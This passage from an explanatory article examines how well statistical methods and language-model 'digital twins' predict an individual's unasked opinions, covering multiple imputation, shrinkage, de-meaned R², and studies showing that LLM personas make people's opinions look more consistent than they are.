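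A system can predict 75% of answers correctly without distinguishing between individuals. If, on each of 20 questions, 75% of people give the same answer, the system can reach that score by predicting the majority answer every time, which gives everyone the same profile. If people's answers to different questions were also unrelated, only about one person in 300 would match that profile on all 20 questions. It would still be the best single guess, because every other profile would match even fewer people.

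### Putting the variation back

Statisticians have a standard way of restoring the lost variation, called multiple imputation. In the 1970s the US Census Bureau filled gaps in its income data by entering one value for each missing answer. According to *Historic overview*, another part of van Buuren's textbook, Fritz Scheuren noticed in 1977 that this made it impossible to calculate the uncertainty of the results properly, and asked the statistician Donald Rubin what to do. Rubin thought one filled-in value (single imputation) couldn't be correct in general, because even a good model leaves the missing answer uncertain. He proposed making several complete versions of the data, perhaps five, each with different values drawn at random from the range that is plausible under the model.

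To draw a value for Joan, the system starts from its best guess of 0.8 and adds a random number with a variance of 0.84, which is how much people like her vary around that guess. Across the population, the variance of the drawn answers is 0.16 + 0.84 = 1, as it is among real people. If the system draws the random parts for immigration and the death penalty separately, the correlation between the two falls back to 0.16, and cross-cutting profiles reappear in about the right numbers.

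Drawing answers at random mostly assigns the less common views to the wrong people, though. Take again the hundred Americans who want abortion to be illegal, about 33 of whom share Joan's view of the death penalty. Recording the likelier answer for everyone gets 67 of them right. A system that draws at random with those odds gives Joan's combination to about 33 people, the correct number. But it picks those people at random, so only about 11 of them really hold that view, and it gets only about 56 of the hundred right overall. The chance that it records Joan's real opinion is one in three.

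The random part also adds to the expected error on each person. A best guess about immigration has an expected squared error of 0.84. A draw adds the variance of the random number, which is also 0.84, for a total of 1.68. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017), on the restoration of damaged images, proves that a draw from the correct conditional distribution always has exactly twice the minimum expected squared error. In Van Buuren's simulations in *Imputation is not prediction*, the typical error was 0.725 for best guesses and 1.025 for draws, which also amounts to a doubling of the squared error.

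The table compares four ways of filling in two unasked questions, each of which has a correlation of 0.4 with one known answer.

| What the system fills in | Variance of the filled-in answers | Correlation between the two | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item mean | 0 | None | 1.00 |
| The known answer, copied across | 1 | 1 | 1.20 |
| The conditional mean | 0.16 | 1 | 0.84 |
| A random draw | 1 | 0.16 | 1.68 |
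| *(Real people)* | *1* | *0.16* | |

Only the draw reproduces the population, and it's the furthest from each person's own answer. Averaging Joan's five versions would reduce the error, but it would also move her estimate back towards 0.8. The versions are useful to her only if the system keeps them separate and treats their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. None of this shows whether assistants that sample this way treat people any better.

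In *Multiple Imputation After 18+ Years*, Rubin (1996) gives the purpose of multiple imputation as valid inference for people who use public databases compiled by others. He didn't design it to recover individuals' values. A researcher using such a database wants to know how many people are poor, or how closely income is related to age, and doesn't care whether one particular family's income is right. An assistant writing to Joan's senator needs to be right about Joan in particular.

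Even for populations, draws are only as accurate as the distribution they come from. *Inference with imputed data* illustrates this with US poverty rates for 2001, when about 44% of the families interviewed had some missing data. The rate was 14.6% using the Census Bureau's filled-in values, but with no assumptions about the missing answers, it could have been anywhere from 11.0% to 31.5%. A system with perfect knowledge of the population wouldn't have this problem, but a real one might base its draws on people who differ from its users.

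### When the lower error is worth having

Pulling guesses towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage, usually works better than the alternatives. If the system took Joan's strong view on abortion as a sign of an equally strong view on immigration, its expected squared error would be 1.20, compared with 1.00 if it ignored her answer and assumed she was average. Shrinking the guess to 0.8 lets the system use her answer and brings the expected error below 1.00.

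In the best-known demonstration, *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) used the batting averages of 18 baseball players after their first 45 at bats of the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of it. One method used each player's early average as the prediction. The other, called shrinkage, moved every player's average about 79% of the way towards the group's average, on a transformed scale. Shrinkage cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 and gave the better prediction for 15 of the 18 players. The theory behind shrinkage guarantees a lower expected total squared error whatever the players' true abilities, provided there are enough players to estimate together.

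The guarantee covers only the total error across players. Efron and Morris point out that the expected squared error for a single player can be more than four times as large with shrinkage as without it. Their example was Roberto Clemente, an exceptional hitter who started the season at .400. Shrinkage predicted .290 for him, and he hit .346 for the rest of the season. The prediction was hardly worse than the unshrunk one, missing by .056 instead of .054, but it made a great hitter look only slightly better than average. The 18 shrunken predictions ranged only from .239 to .290, while the real averages ranged from .200 to .346.

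Pericchi and Perez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, trace the problem to combining squared error with a prior in which exceptional people are extremely rare. A prior is what a system assumes about a person before it has any evidence. This combination moves everyone towards the average by the same proportion, however unusual their record. A prior that allows for more exceptions would leave players like Clemente closer to their own results, because his 45 at bats were direct evidence of how well he batted. An assistant has no such evidence of Joan's opinion on a question it hasn't asked, so it can't tell that she is an exception there.

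Whether to use shrinkage depends on what the guesses are for. It suits cases where a system makes many separate guesses, small errors do little harm, and a gain for one person can reasonably offset a loss for another. Choosing how much technical detail to include in answers to a million users is probably such a case.

The best statistical guesses about individuals are poorly suited to describing a population, because they vary less than the people do. *Shrink Responsibly* (2026) discusses this problem in estimates of how much individual schools add to their pupils' results. For elementary schools, shrinking the estimates toward the average reduced the mean squared error by 24%, but the shrunken estimates varied less than the schools really do. *Posterior Average Effects* (2019) gives the formula for a similar problem with teachers. If a share ρ of the variance in the raw estimates is real,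 the shrunken estimates have only ρ times the true variance. A company that relied on profiles completed with such guesses would underestimate how divided its users are and how many have cross-cutting views. *Triple‐goal estimates in two‐stage hierarchical models* (Shen and Louis, 1998) adds that estimates with the lowest squared error can also be poor for ranking people, so a system that used them to find its most unusual users might pick the wrong ones.

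The argument is weakest when the assistant acts for one person and relies on several guesses at once. Joan's letter to her senator may depend on her views on immigration, unions and the death penalty, and it will go out under her name. Accurate letters for other users don't make up for an inaccurate one for her, so the average error across users doesn't measure how well the assistant did for Joan.

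## How accurately do language models predict one person's unasked answers?

The usual published figure for a language model's accuracy has the same weakness, because it also averages over many people and questions. It is often around 75%, which a system can again reach by predicting the same answers for everyone.

### What an accuracy of 75% can hide

Researchers often score a prediction by how close it comes to the person's real answer. They divide the size of the miss by the largest possible miss and subtract the result from 1. On a scale from 1 to 5, the largest possible miss is 4 points, so a prediction that misses by 1 point counts as 75% accurate.

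Suppose ten people say how much immigration they want on that scale, and their answers are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5. A system that predicts the item mean, 3, for all ten is off by 0.8 points on average, so it scores 80%. Its prediction for Joan, who answered 5, scores only 50%.

Tests on real people show the same problem. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins of Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions, mostly about personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences. They then put the same questions to the people and their twins in 19 new studies, on subjects ranging from hiring algorithms to political misinformation. Together, the studies had 1,784 participants and measured 164 outcomes. The work has since appeared in *Science Advances*, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*.

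| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 62.9% | 0.001 |
| Model told nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.080 |
| Model given 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.145 |
| Model given the person's full record | 74.8% | 0.197 |

Random answers were 63% accurate. A model given no information about the participants was 73.4% accurate, and giving it their full records raised that by only 1.4 points. The model was not significantly more accurate with the full records than with the 14 demographic facts alone.

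The last column of the table is more informative. For each question, Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, then averaged over the questions. This shows whether the twins with higher answers belong to the people with higher answers. A system that predicts the item mean for everyone gets no credit, because its predictions don't vary. (The model that knew nothing scored slightly above zero because some studies showed different versions of a question to different people.)

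On this measure the full record helped, but a correlation of 0.197 is still low. If answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.2 means that the twins of two randomly chosen people would be in the same order as the people themselves about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The full record improved the correlation but left accuracy almost unchanged. Peng and colleagues explain this with an example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. If the demographic twins both predict 3, each is off by one point. If the full twins predict 3 and 5, each is still off by one point, but the predictions are now in the right order, which improves the correlation. On one real outcome of this kind, the correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 89.2% to 90.7%.

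Information beyond demographics also had a limited effect on the twins' answers, which were, on average, 13% of the scale away from those of twins built from demographics alone and 25% away from the real person's. Changing the model or its settings didn't help much. The best configuration reached a correlation of 0.232, and a summary about a tenth as long as the full record did about as well as the record itself. Averages like these also hide differences in accuracy between groups of people.

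### Taking out the item mean

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reviewed 52 empirical papers that used language models in place of human respondents. Only six compared the predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions. All six averaged some measure of error or agreement, and none checked whether the model did better than predicting the item mean.

Their alternative is de-meaned R². It starts by subtracting the item mean from both the answer and the prediction, which leaves two deviations for every pair of a person and a question. De-meaned R² is the squared correlation between them:

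de-meaned R² = [corr(zₚᵢ − z̄ᵢ, ẑₚᵢ − z̄ᵢ)]²

Here zₚᵢ is person p's answer to question i, ẑₚᵢ is the model's prediction of that answer, and z̄ᵢ is the mean answer to question i. All answers are first converted to a 0–100 scale so that different questions can be combined in one calculation.

Joan's deviation in the example above is +2. The system that predicts 3 for everyone gives everyone, including Joan, a deviation of 0, so its 80% accuracy doesn't count toward this score. A system that predicted every deviation exactly would score 100%, but so would one that predicted every deviation at half its real size, so a good score doesn't rule out flattening.

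Ahn and colleagues applied this to four public datasets, using predictions from the original researchers' models. Twin-2K-500 is the survey Peng and colleagues used to make their twins. ANES is a survey of American voters, here from the 2016 election, and SocSci210 is a collection of social science experiments. The definition of accuracy varies between datasets, so the accuracy figures can be compared only within a row.

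| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-study | GPT-4.1 | 75.8% | 76.9% | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 75.6% | 5.3% |
| ANES | GPT-3 | 75.3% | 76.6% | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | Socrates, trained on other experiments | 71.4% | 73.3% | 1.8% |

In all four, giving everyone the average answer was more accurate than using the language model. The models did pick up something about individuals, but not much. When Ahn and colleagues randomly swapped the mega-study's predictions between participants 10,000 times, de-meaned R² dropped from 4.4% to almost nothing every time.

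The comparison is a little unfair to the models because calculating the item mean requires other people's answers to the same question, which the models didn't have. GPT-4.1's estimates of the average answer in the mega-study were off by about 9 points out of 100, which lowers its accuracy regardless of how well it tells people apart. But correcting for these errors raises its de-meaned R² only to 5.7%. Whether an assistant has the item mean depends on the question. A company that gives thousands of users the same questionnaire can calculate it, but nobody can for a ballot measure that appeared last week.

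Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, found much the same with a different kind of model. They tested 14 models that return a probability for every point on a rating scale instead of a single answer. Each model received 11 facts about a Lithuanian employee, such as age, position and sector, and forecast that person's answers to 68 questions about work. Every model's forecasts were worse than a baseline based on how often other respondents had chosen each answer. A regression trained on other employees improved on that baseline by only 1.0%, so the 11 facts probably contained very little information about how an individual would answer.

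### How much of a deviation could be predicted?

How good a de-meaned R² of 5% is depends on how much of the remaining variation is random. To find out, Ahn and colleagues used 49 questions that Twin-2K-500 participants had answered twice, typically about four weeks apart. They estimate that 61.2% of the variation in people's deviations is stable and 38.8% is noise. The stable share is close to the roughly 55% that Lauderdale and colleagues' figures imply for policy questions. Since no system can predict noise, the highest possible de-meaned R² is about 61%, and GPT-4.1-mini reached about 9% of that.

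Only 6.4 percentage points of the stable variation come from a general tendency to give high or low answers whatever the question. The other 54.8 points are the person-by-item signal, the stable part of a deviation that is specific to one question.

The person-by-item signal includes more than what Lauderdale and colleagues call idiosyncrasy. A consistent conservative who gives high answers to some questions and low answers to others also produces this signal, and a system could in principle predict those answers from ideology. Joan's wish for more immigration is also part of the signal, but her ideology would shift a system's prediction in the wrong direction.

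GPT-4.1-mini recovered about 10% of the person-by-item signal. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%, and would have recovered more if those answers had contained no noise. The signal is therefore real, but a completion system can't be expected to recover as much of it, because it has no earlier answer to an unasked question.

A fairer comparison is with a simpler method that uses the same records. Ahn and colleagues trained a ridge regression, which keeps its weights small so that it reacts less to chance patterns. For each question, it learned from other participants how answers in the records relate to answers to that question, and then predicted the answers of people it had not seen. Its de-meaned R² was 15.4% on Twin-2K-500 and 9.0% on the mega-study, compared with 5.3% and 4.4% for the language models. The records therefore contain two or three times as much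 information about these people as the language models extracted. Even so, 15.4% is only a quarter of the stable variation. Much of what makes someone's answer to a new question different from other people's may not be in a record of 500 other answers, or may not be in a form that a regression can use.

### Policy questions and other questions

Most of those 49 questions have little to do with a value profile, and many come from experiments on how people reason and make economic choices. The language model did far better on the ten that asked whether participants supported particular policies, where it recovered 13.4 percentage points of the variation in deviations, out of 55.7 points of person-by-item signal. On 29 questions unrelated to the policy task, it recovered 0.4 points out of 49.7.

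That is about a quarter of the signal for policy questions and less than a hundredth for the others. Ahn and colleagues can't tell whether the records lacked information about the other questions or the model failed to use it. The policy figure is more relevant to an assistant that guesses people's political opinions, but it comes from only ten questions and from a model that had hundreds of known answers. It also fits poorly with the mega-study, in which Peng and colleagues found lower correlations for political outcomes than for others. The political outcomes in that study were more varied than support for a policy, and included participants' opinions of people who donate to both parties.

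### More information, newer models and more training

Adding information about a person improves predictions, but only slightly. In the mega-study, de-meaned R² was 0.1% with no personal information, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full record. The newer models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples, had mixed effects. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, the spread of its predictions in the mega-study rose from 63% of the real spread to 93%. But the person-by-item signal it recovered fell from 4.3 percentage points to 1.7, and its estimates of the average answers got worse. In Twin-2K-500, a fine-tuned model recovered 0.5 points, compared with 5.7 for the original. As with random draws in multiple imputation, the extra variation mostly didn't match how individual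 people actually differed.

Fine-tuned models can also look more accurate than they are if researchers test them on experiments from their training. One version of Socrates had a de-meaned R² of 7.6% on the experiments it had trained on and 0.7% on new ones. GPT-4o-mini, which had no such training, scored 1.8% on the new ones.

### More favourable results

Other researchers have had more success. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults and had an AI interview each of them for about two hours about their lives and their views on society. The participants also filled in surveys, including the core of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 reads what a participant said and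 predicts answers it has not seen.

The researchers counted a prediction as accurate only if it exactly matched the option the participant chose. They also reported the baseline that Ahn and colleagues found missing elsewhere. Guessing the most common answer for everyone was right 59.3% of the time on 150 GSS questions. When participants answered again two weeks later, they matched their own first answers 79.5% of the time.

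| What the model was given | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |

Predictions from demographics were barely more accurate than guessing the most common answer, and predictions from a paragraph that people had written about themselves were no better than those from demographics. Using the interview closed half the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and people's own consistency, and using the interview and survey together closed two thirds of it. These gains were much larger than those in the mega-study.

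How good these results look depends on the baseline. Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by people's own consistency, which turns the interview-based model's 69.4% accuracy into 87%. Always predicting the most common answer would score 75% by the same calculation. In Twin-2K-500, predicting each question's mean answer reaches 93% of people's own consistency, compared with 89% for the language model.

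Park and colleagues took some care to make sure that the interviews didn't simply give the answers away. They compared every GSS question with every interview question and removed 27 GSS questions that overlapped. The transcripts still state the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and give grounds for inferring about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. That is a perfectly good inference, but it concerns the person's circumstances more than their values. (Several of the researchers have stakes in companies that build such simulations, although they designed the study and collected the data before founding them.)

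Sorensen and colleagues used one language model to summarise each person's example ratings in a written value profile, and a second to predict the person's further ratings from that profile. The profiles kept over 70% of the usable information in the example ratings.

The 70% is a share of usable information, not the accuracy of the predictions. Usable information is how much knowing something about a person reduces the second model's prediction error, which is measured by the probability the model gave to the person's real answer. If the average error were 1.00 for a model that knows nothing about the person, 0.90 for one that sees the examples and 0.93 for one that sees the written profile, the profile would keep 0.07 of a possible 0.10, or 70%, even though the examples removed only a tenth of the error. The figure shows that little is lost by putting the examples into prose, but not how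 well either one predicts the person's answers.

Sorensen and colleagues also trained the second model on ratings by other people in the same dataset, which a general-purpose assistant would not have. In their survey of American political opinions, sorting people into eight types worked about as well as giving each person an individual profile. Two types kept about half of the information and largely separated liberals from conservatives. This was also the only dataset in which demographics, which here included party affiliation, were more informative than the written profiles. A description that sounds personal may therefore contain little beyond the person's political type, which would be a poor guide to Joan.

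### Why the results differ so much

Studies disagree partly because they measure accuracy differently. A figure such as 75% accuracy or 87% of people's own consistency includes the accuracy a system would get by guessing the average or most common answer for everyone. Correlations can mislead in the same way when researchers calculate them across questions for each person instead of across people for each question. Some questions get high answers from nearly everyone, so a system that predicts which questions those are will correlate highly with participants' answers even if it can't distinguish between them. Peng and colleagues give this as a reason why their correlations were much lower than those Park and colleagues originally reported.

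Measurement can't be the whole explanation, though. Using interviews, Park and colleagues' system beat guessing the most common answer by ten percentage points, which a system can't do without distinguishing people. *Synthetic Personalities*, which tested twins of 500 members of a German household panel, allows an even more direct comparison because it calculates correlations across people for each question, as Peng and colleagues did. Its best result is 0.59, three times theirs. Even twins given only demographics reached correlations of 0.25 to 0.36, higher than the mega-study's twins reached with their full records.

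The German questions were mostly about people's circumstances, such as work, housing, income and migration. Only 7 of the 183 questions the twins were tested on concerned attitudes, values or personality. Circumstances constrain one another in a way that opinions don't. For example, a pensioner who lives alone will give predictable answers to many questions about jobs and children. The researchers had also split a single questionnaire at random into known and unasked questions, so many of the unasked questions were probably closely related to known ones.

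Similarity between the known and predicted questions probably explains a good part of Park and colleagues' results too. When a simulation predicted a GSS answer from survey data, it was given the participant's answers to all the GSS questions except those being predicted at the time. None of these duplicated the predicted questions, but a survey that asks about several aspects of religion or several government programmes will contain many similar questions. The mega-study's twins, by contrast, had to predict reactions to new studies from a record mostly about personality and reasoning.

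Park and colleagues' data support this explanation. Besides answering the GSS, their participants played games with real money, in which they decided how much to share with other players or how far to trust them. Even with both the interviews and the surveys, the model predicted these choices no better than if it had guessed the average choice for everyone. Its average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for guessing the average. The people, transcripts and model were the same as before, but a person's life story and opinions are little help in predicting how they will divide money with a stranger.

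The studies also used different models. Claude Opus 5.5 is newer than any model Ahn and colleagues tested on the mega-study, and it might do better there than GPT-4.1 did. But Park and colleagues also tested a much smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, which got 69.0% of GSS answers right from the interview and survey without extra training. That is less than four points behind Opus 5.5 and far above what Opus 5.5 scored from demographics, so the information about the person evidently mattered more than the choice of model.

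Fine-tuning the same open model raised its accuracy to 75.2%, the best result in the study. This seems to contradict Ahn and colleagues, but Park and colleagues had trained the model on other participants' answers to the same questions it had to predict. Peng and colleagues' fine-tuned model had to answer new questions, and so did Socrates in the tests where it did worse. Fine-tuning may therefore be worthwhile for a company that fills in one fixed questionnaire for all its users, but it may be of little use when Joan asks about something no questionnaire covered.

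### What a few onboarding answers reveal

An assistant that asks a few questions at sign-up doesn't have 500 answers or a two-hour interview to work from. The closest published test of this situation is in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (Ma and Powell, 2025). Ma and Powell asked 376 Americans how much they agreed with 64 statements about society, on a five-point scale. In their third study, they gave GPT-4o three or eight of a person's answers and had it predict that person's answer to another statement.

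Ma and Powell chose the known answers in two ways. In one condition, they used the answers to the statements most similar in meaning to the one GPT-4o had to predict. In the other, they left out all similar statements and chose from the rest those whose answers were most closely correlated with answers to the target statement among the participants. For comparison, they trained a random forest, a statistical model that combines many decision trees, on other participants' answers to the same statements. They treated its accuracy as an estimate of the highest accuracy anyone could reach from the known answers.

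| Known answers | GPT-4o | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 on similar statements | 43.5% | 47.7% |
| 8 on similar statements | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| 3 on dissimilar statements | 40.4% | 44.4% |
| 8 on dissimilar statements | 41.9% | 45.5% |

These figures are for exact matches, and Ma and Powell put chance at 29.4%. In every row, the language model's accuracy was roughly three quarters of the way from chance to the random forest's, even though the model hadn't seen anyone else's answers. It could infer something about a person's views on one subject from their views on a very different one. This had been in doubt because earlier tests had mostly used known answers that resembled the one being predicted.

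Even the random forest was wrong about a person's answers about half the time or more, so a better language model given the same few answers would have only limited room to improve. The forest learned from fewer than 400 people, and a larger sample might show somewhat more room for improvement. Going from three known answers to eight improved GPT-4o's accuracy by less than two percentage points. Exact matching is a strict test, though, since it counts "agree" as wrong for someone who strongly agrees.

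Ma and Powell's conditions also made prediction easier than a real onboarding questionnaire would. They picked a new set of known answers for each statement, and in the dissimilar condition they used the participants' own data to find the most informative ones. An assistant has to use the same few answers for every guess. Joan's answers about church and abortion might be among the best predictors of her views on school prayer, but the assistant will also use them to guess her views on immigration and unions. Its accuracy on those subjects is likely to be below 40% on a five-point scale, and even lower for people with cross-cutting views.

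The mega-study shows how little even a long record can reveal about a person's views on unfamiliar subjects, but it understates how well a system can predict political opinions. Park and colleagues' main results overstate what a system can do with a short questionnaire, because their simulations drew on two-hour interviews. In a more relevant test, they deleted a random 80% of each transcript, leaving the equivalent of about 24 minutes of conversation, and accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining fragments came from all parts of the interview, so a real 24-minute conversation might cover fewer topics. It would still be a much better basis for a value profile than a few multiple-choice answers or the paragraphs that participants wrote about themselves.

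## Do language models make people's opinions too consistent?

When a language model is wrong about Joan, it tends to make her look more typical than she is. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found that the opinions in language models' answers are much more consistent with one another than people's opinions are.

Guessing from correct averages would already make people's opinions look somewhat too consistent. To show that language models exaggerate further, researchers have to find more consistency than accurate guessing would produce.

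### Measuring constraint

The simplest measure is the average correlation between opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and health care for veterans. Closely related questions are less useful, because real people's answers to them are strongly correlated too.

Other measures summarise all the correlations in a survey at once. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of answers that accounts for the most variation. This combination, called the first principal component, often resembles a left–right scale in political surveys. The larger its share of the variation, the better a single number describes everybody's opinions.

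The analysis then finds further components until there are as many as there are questions. If their variances are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the participation ratio estimates how many independent dimensions the answers contain:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The table shows how the measures are related for 15 questions, if every two questions have the same correlation.

| Correlation between any two questions | Share of the first component | Effective dimensions |
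|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 15 |
| 0.2 | 25% | 9.6 |
| 0.4 | 44% | 4.6 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 |

Researchers also calculate how much of the variation a trait such as party explains. This shows how closely people's answers follow a type.

### How large the excess is

Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared the answers of 28 language models with those of respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 questions about attitudes. The models answered as personas with demographic traits. Their answers showed substantially more constraint than people's, meaning that the answer to one question was a better guide to the answers to others. This was true both of the share of variation explained by the first principal component and of a second measure that reflects every link between the answers. The models overemphasised the main dimension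 of American opinion and missed smaller ones.

Barrie and Cerina also measured how much constraint remained after accounting for the persona's traits. It fell much further for the models than for people. Opinions in the models' answers go together largely because they follow from the same traits, whereas people's opinions are also linked in ways that demographics don't capture.

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) measured this excess consistency using three American surveys. One asked 622 people 14 questions about climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. The others were the 2024 General Social Survey and a survey about federal spending. Each persona listed a real respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. In the table, the value for human respondents is 1.

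| Compared with people | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.6–2.4 | 2.0–3.2 | 4.6 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.4–1.8 | 1.6–1.8 | 2.2 |
| Spread of opinion within a party | 0.8–0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Share of variation explained by party | 2.5–3.2 | 3.2–4.3 | 7.6 |

Two separate samples of people differed by no more than 8% on the first measure, so chance can't explain these results. Correlations between questions on the same issue were also too high, but by less.

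GPT-6.1-Sol, the only frontier model of the three, was the most extreme on every measure. That doesn't establish that better models exaggerate more, because Bang and colleagues tested it on only one survey. It also answered all of a persona's questions in a single response, so its earlier answers could have influenced the later ones.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, asked each question separately so that a model's answer to one could not influence its answer to another. They drew 14,000 people from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and built a persona for each person from 31 facts: their country, nine facts about their circumstances, and their own ratings of 21 values, such as following traditions or caring for nature. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions that the real people had also answered,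 on topics including trust, immigration, religion and climate change.

People's answers had a participation ratio of 9.67, compared with 5.03 for Gemini's personas and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini's. The typical correlation between two questions was therefore about 0.2 among people and just under 0.4 among the personas.

### More than accurate guessing would produce

The participation ratio alone doesn't show that the models exaggerate, because a system that always gave the best guess would also have too few dimensions. The share of variation explained by the persona doesn't show it either, because that share would be 100% for a system that gave a perfect average for each persona. It was about 70% for Gemini and 73% for GPT-5-mini, compared with 19% for people.

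The size of the differences between personas is a better test. For people and for each model, Suchecki and Florès divided the variation that the persona accounts for by the total variation in people's answers. The result was 0.192 for people, 0.617 for Gemini and 0.468 for GPT-5-mini. A model that always gave the average answer of the people who fit each persona would also score 0.192. Gemini's score was 3.2 times as high, and GPT-5-mini's was 2.4 times as high.

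The excess was largest on questions about authority and trust. On whether obedience and respect for authority are the most important values for children to learn, the persona explained 0.228 of the variation among people. For both models the figure was about 1.22, so the differences they created between personas were larger than the total variation among real people, including the part that no persona could predict.

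Where people's answers implied that two personas should differ by 1 point, they differed on average by 1.15 points in Gemini's answers and 0.91 in GPT-5-mini's. Gemini thus enlarged real differences only slightly, and GPT-5-mini slightly shrank them, so much of the remaining excess must consist of differences that real people with those traits don't show.

The gap between the parties provides a similar test. Correct averages for Democrats and Republicans would reproduce the real gap, but the gap in Bang and colleagues' results was 1.4 to 2.2 times too large. Even with correct averages, recording the likelier answer for everyone can exaggerate the gap. If 60% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats support a policy, this turns a 20-point gap into a 100-point one. This might explain part of Gemini's excess in the European study, because Suchecki and Florès had set it to give its most likely answer.

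It doesn't explain the results for Qwen and Gemma, because Bang and colleagues drew each answer at random using the model's probabilities. They also drew answers without a language model, from the real distribution within each party. In the survey about climate and taxes, these draws produced correlations between unrelated issues that were about half as strong as among people. The draws used only party, and adding the persona's other traits would probably strengthen the correlations somewhat. But accurate draws wouldn't normally produce stronger correlations than people's answers do, and the two models' correlations were 1.7 and 2.8 times as strong as people's.

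An earlier, often striking result is weaker evidence that models exaggerate how consistent people's opinions are. In their second study, Ma and Powell gave GPT-4o one answer at a time and asked it to predict another. They used 20,160 prompts to cover every pair of their 64 statements and each of the five possible known answers. For each pair, they calculated the correlation between the known answers and the predictions.

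GPT-4o largely reproduced the pattern of correlations found among people. The two sets of correlations correlated at 0.77, and at 0.72 when Ma and Powell considered only statements with dissimilar meanings. But the human correlations were mostly moderate, ranging from −0.65 to 0.76, while GPT-4o's clustered near −1 and 1.

Accurate best guesses could look much the same. Suppose two statements have a correlation of 0.4, and the average answer to both is 3 on the five-point scale. For known answers from 1 to 5, the best guesses are 2.2, 2.6, 3.0, 3.4 and 3.8, which round to 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. The correlation between the known answers and the rounded guesses is 0.89, even though the system has estimated the link between the two opinions correctly. Ma and Powell's results show that GPT-4o can identify which opinions go together, but they can't show whether it overestimates the strength of those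 links.

### Could noise in people's answers explain the difference?

Noise in people's answers weakens the correlations among them. A language model with less noisy answers could therefore look too consistent even if it had estimated every link between opinions correctly.

Bang and colleagues checked this against respondents who had answered the same questions twice, ten days apart. After they adjusted the models' answers to match the overall frequencies in the survey, Qwen's answers were only 62% as reliable as people's. That extra noise should have made its correlations weaker than people's, but they were 1.5 times as strong. When they matched the frequencies within each party instead, Qwen was 52% as reliable and its correlations were 1.2 times as strong.

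Dividing each of these ratios by the model's relative reliability roughly removes the effect of noise. Qwen's correlations are then 2.3 to 2.5 times the human level. GPT-6.1-Sol answered more steadily than people do, with a relative reliability of 1.38 before any adjustment. This explains part of its ratio of 4.6, but the corrected ratio is still about 3.4. People sometimes really changed their minds between their first and second answers, so if anything this correction understates how far the models' correlations exceed the human level.

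To address the same objection, Suchecki and Florès asked how noisy people's answers would have to be for the persona to explain their stable variation as well as it explains GPT-5-mini's. On a typical question, more than three quarters of the variation among people would have to be noise. Lauderdale and colleagues estimated the unstable share at 45%, and Ahn and colleagues estimated it at 39%. Unreliable answers would therefore account for some of the gap between people and the model, but far from all of it.

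Ordinary noise doesn't affect the comparison of 0.192 with 0.617 and 0.468 either, because nobody can predict noise from a persona. Respondents who answer completely at random would matter more, since they make the average differences between groups look smaller. But to account for the whole excess, more than a third of the sample would have to answer at random, even on questions as simple as how religious they are.

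### Why do models exaggerate?

One explanation is that a language model relies too heavily on whichever fact in the persona is closest in meaning to the question. Suchecki and Florès estimated each fact's contribution by adding the facts to a statistical model in many different orders and averaging how much each one improved the predictions. On personal responsibility for climate change, caring for nature accounted for 25% of the persona's predictive power for people's answers, 54% for Gemini's and 62% for GPT-5-mini's. Country was the best predictor of people's answers. On whether the government should reduce income differences, valuing equal treatment accounted for 14% for people's answers and 67% for GPT-5-mini's.

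The models used at least as many facts as are needed to predict people's answers, but different ones. The 21 values accounted for about 37% of the predictable part of people's answers, 53% of Gemini's and 70% of GPT-5-mini's. If a model's answers to many questions depend on the same few values, those answers will move together, which would explain the low number of dimensions. Suchecki and Florès offer this link as an interpretation and haven't tested it directly.

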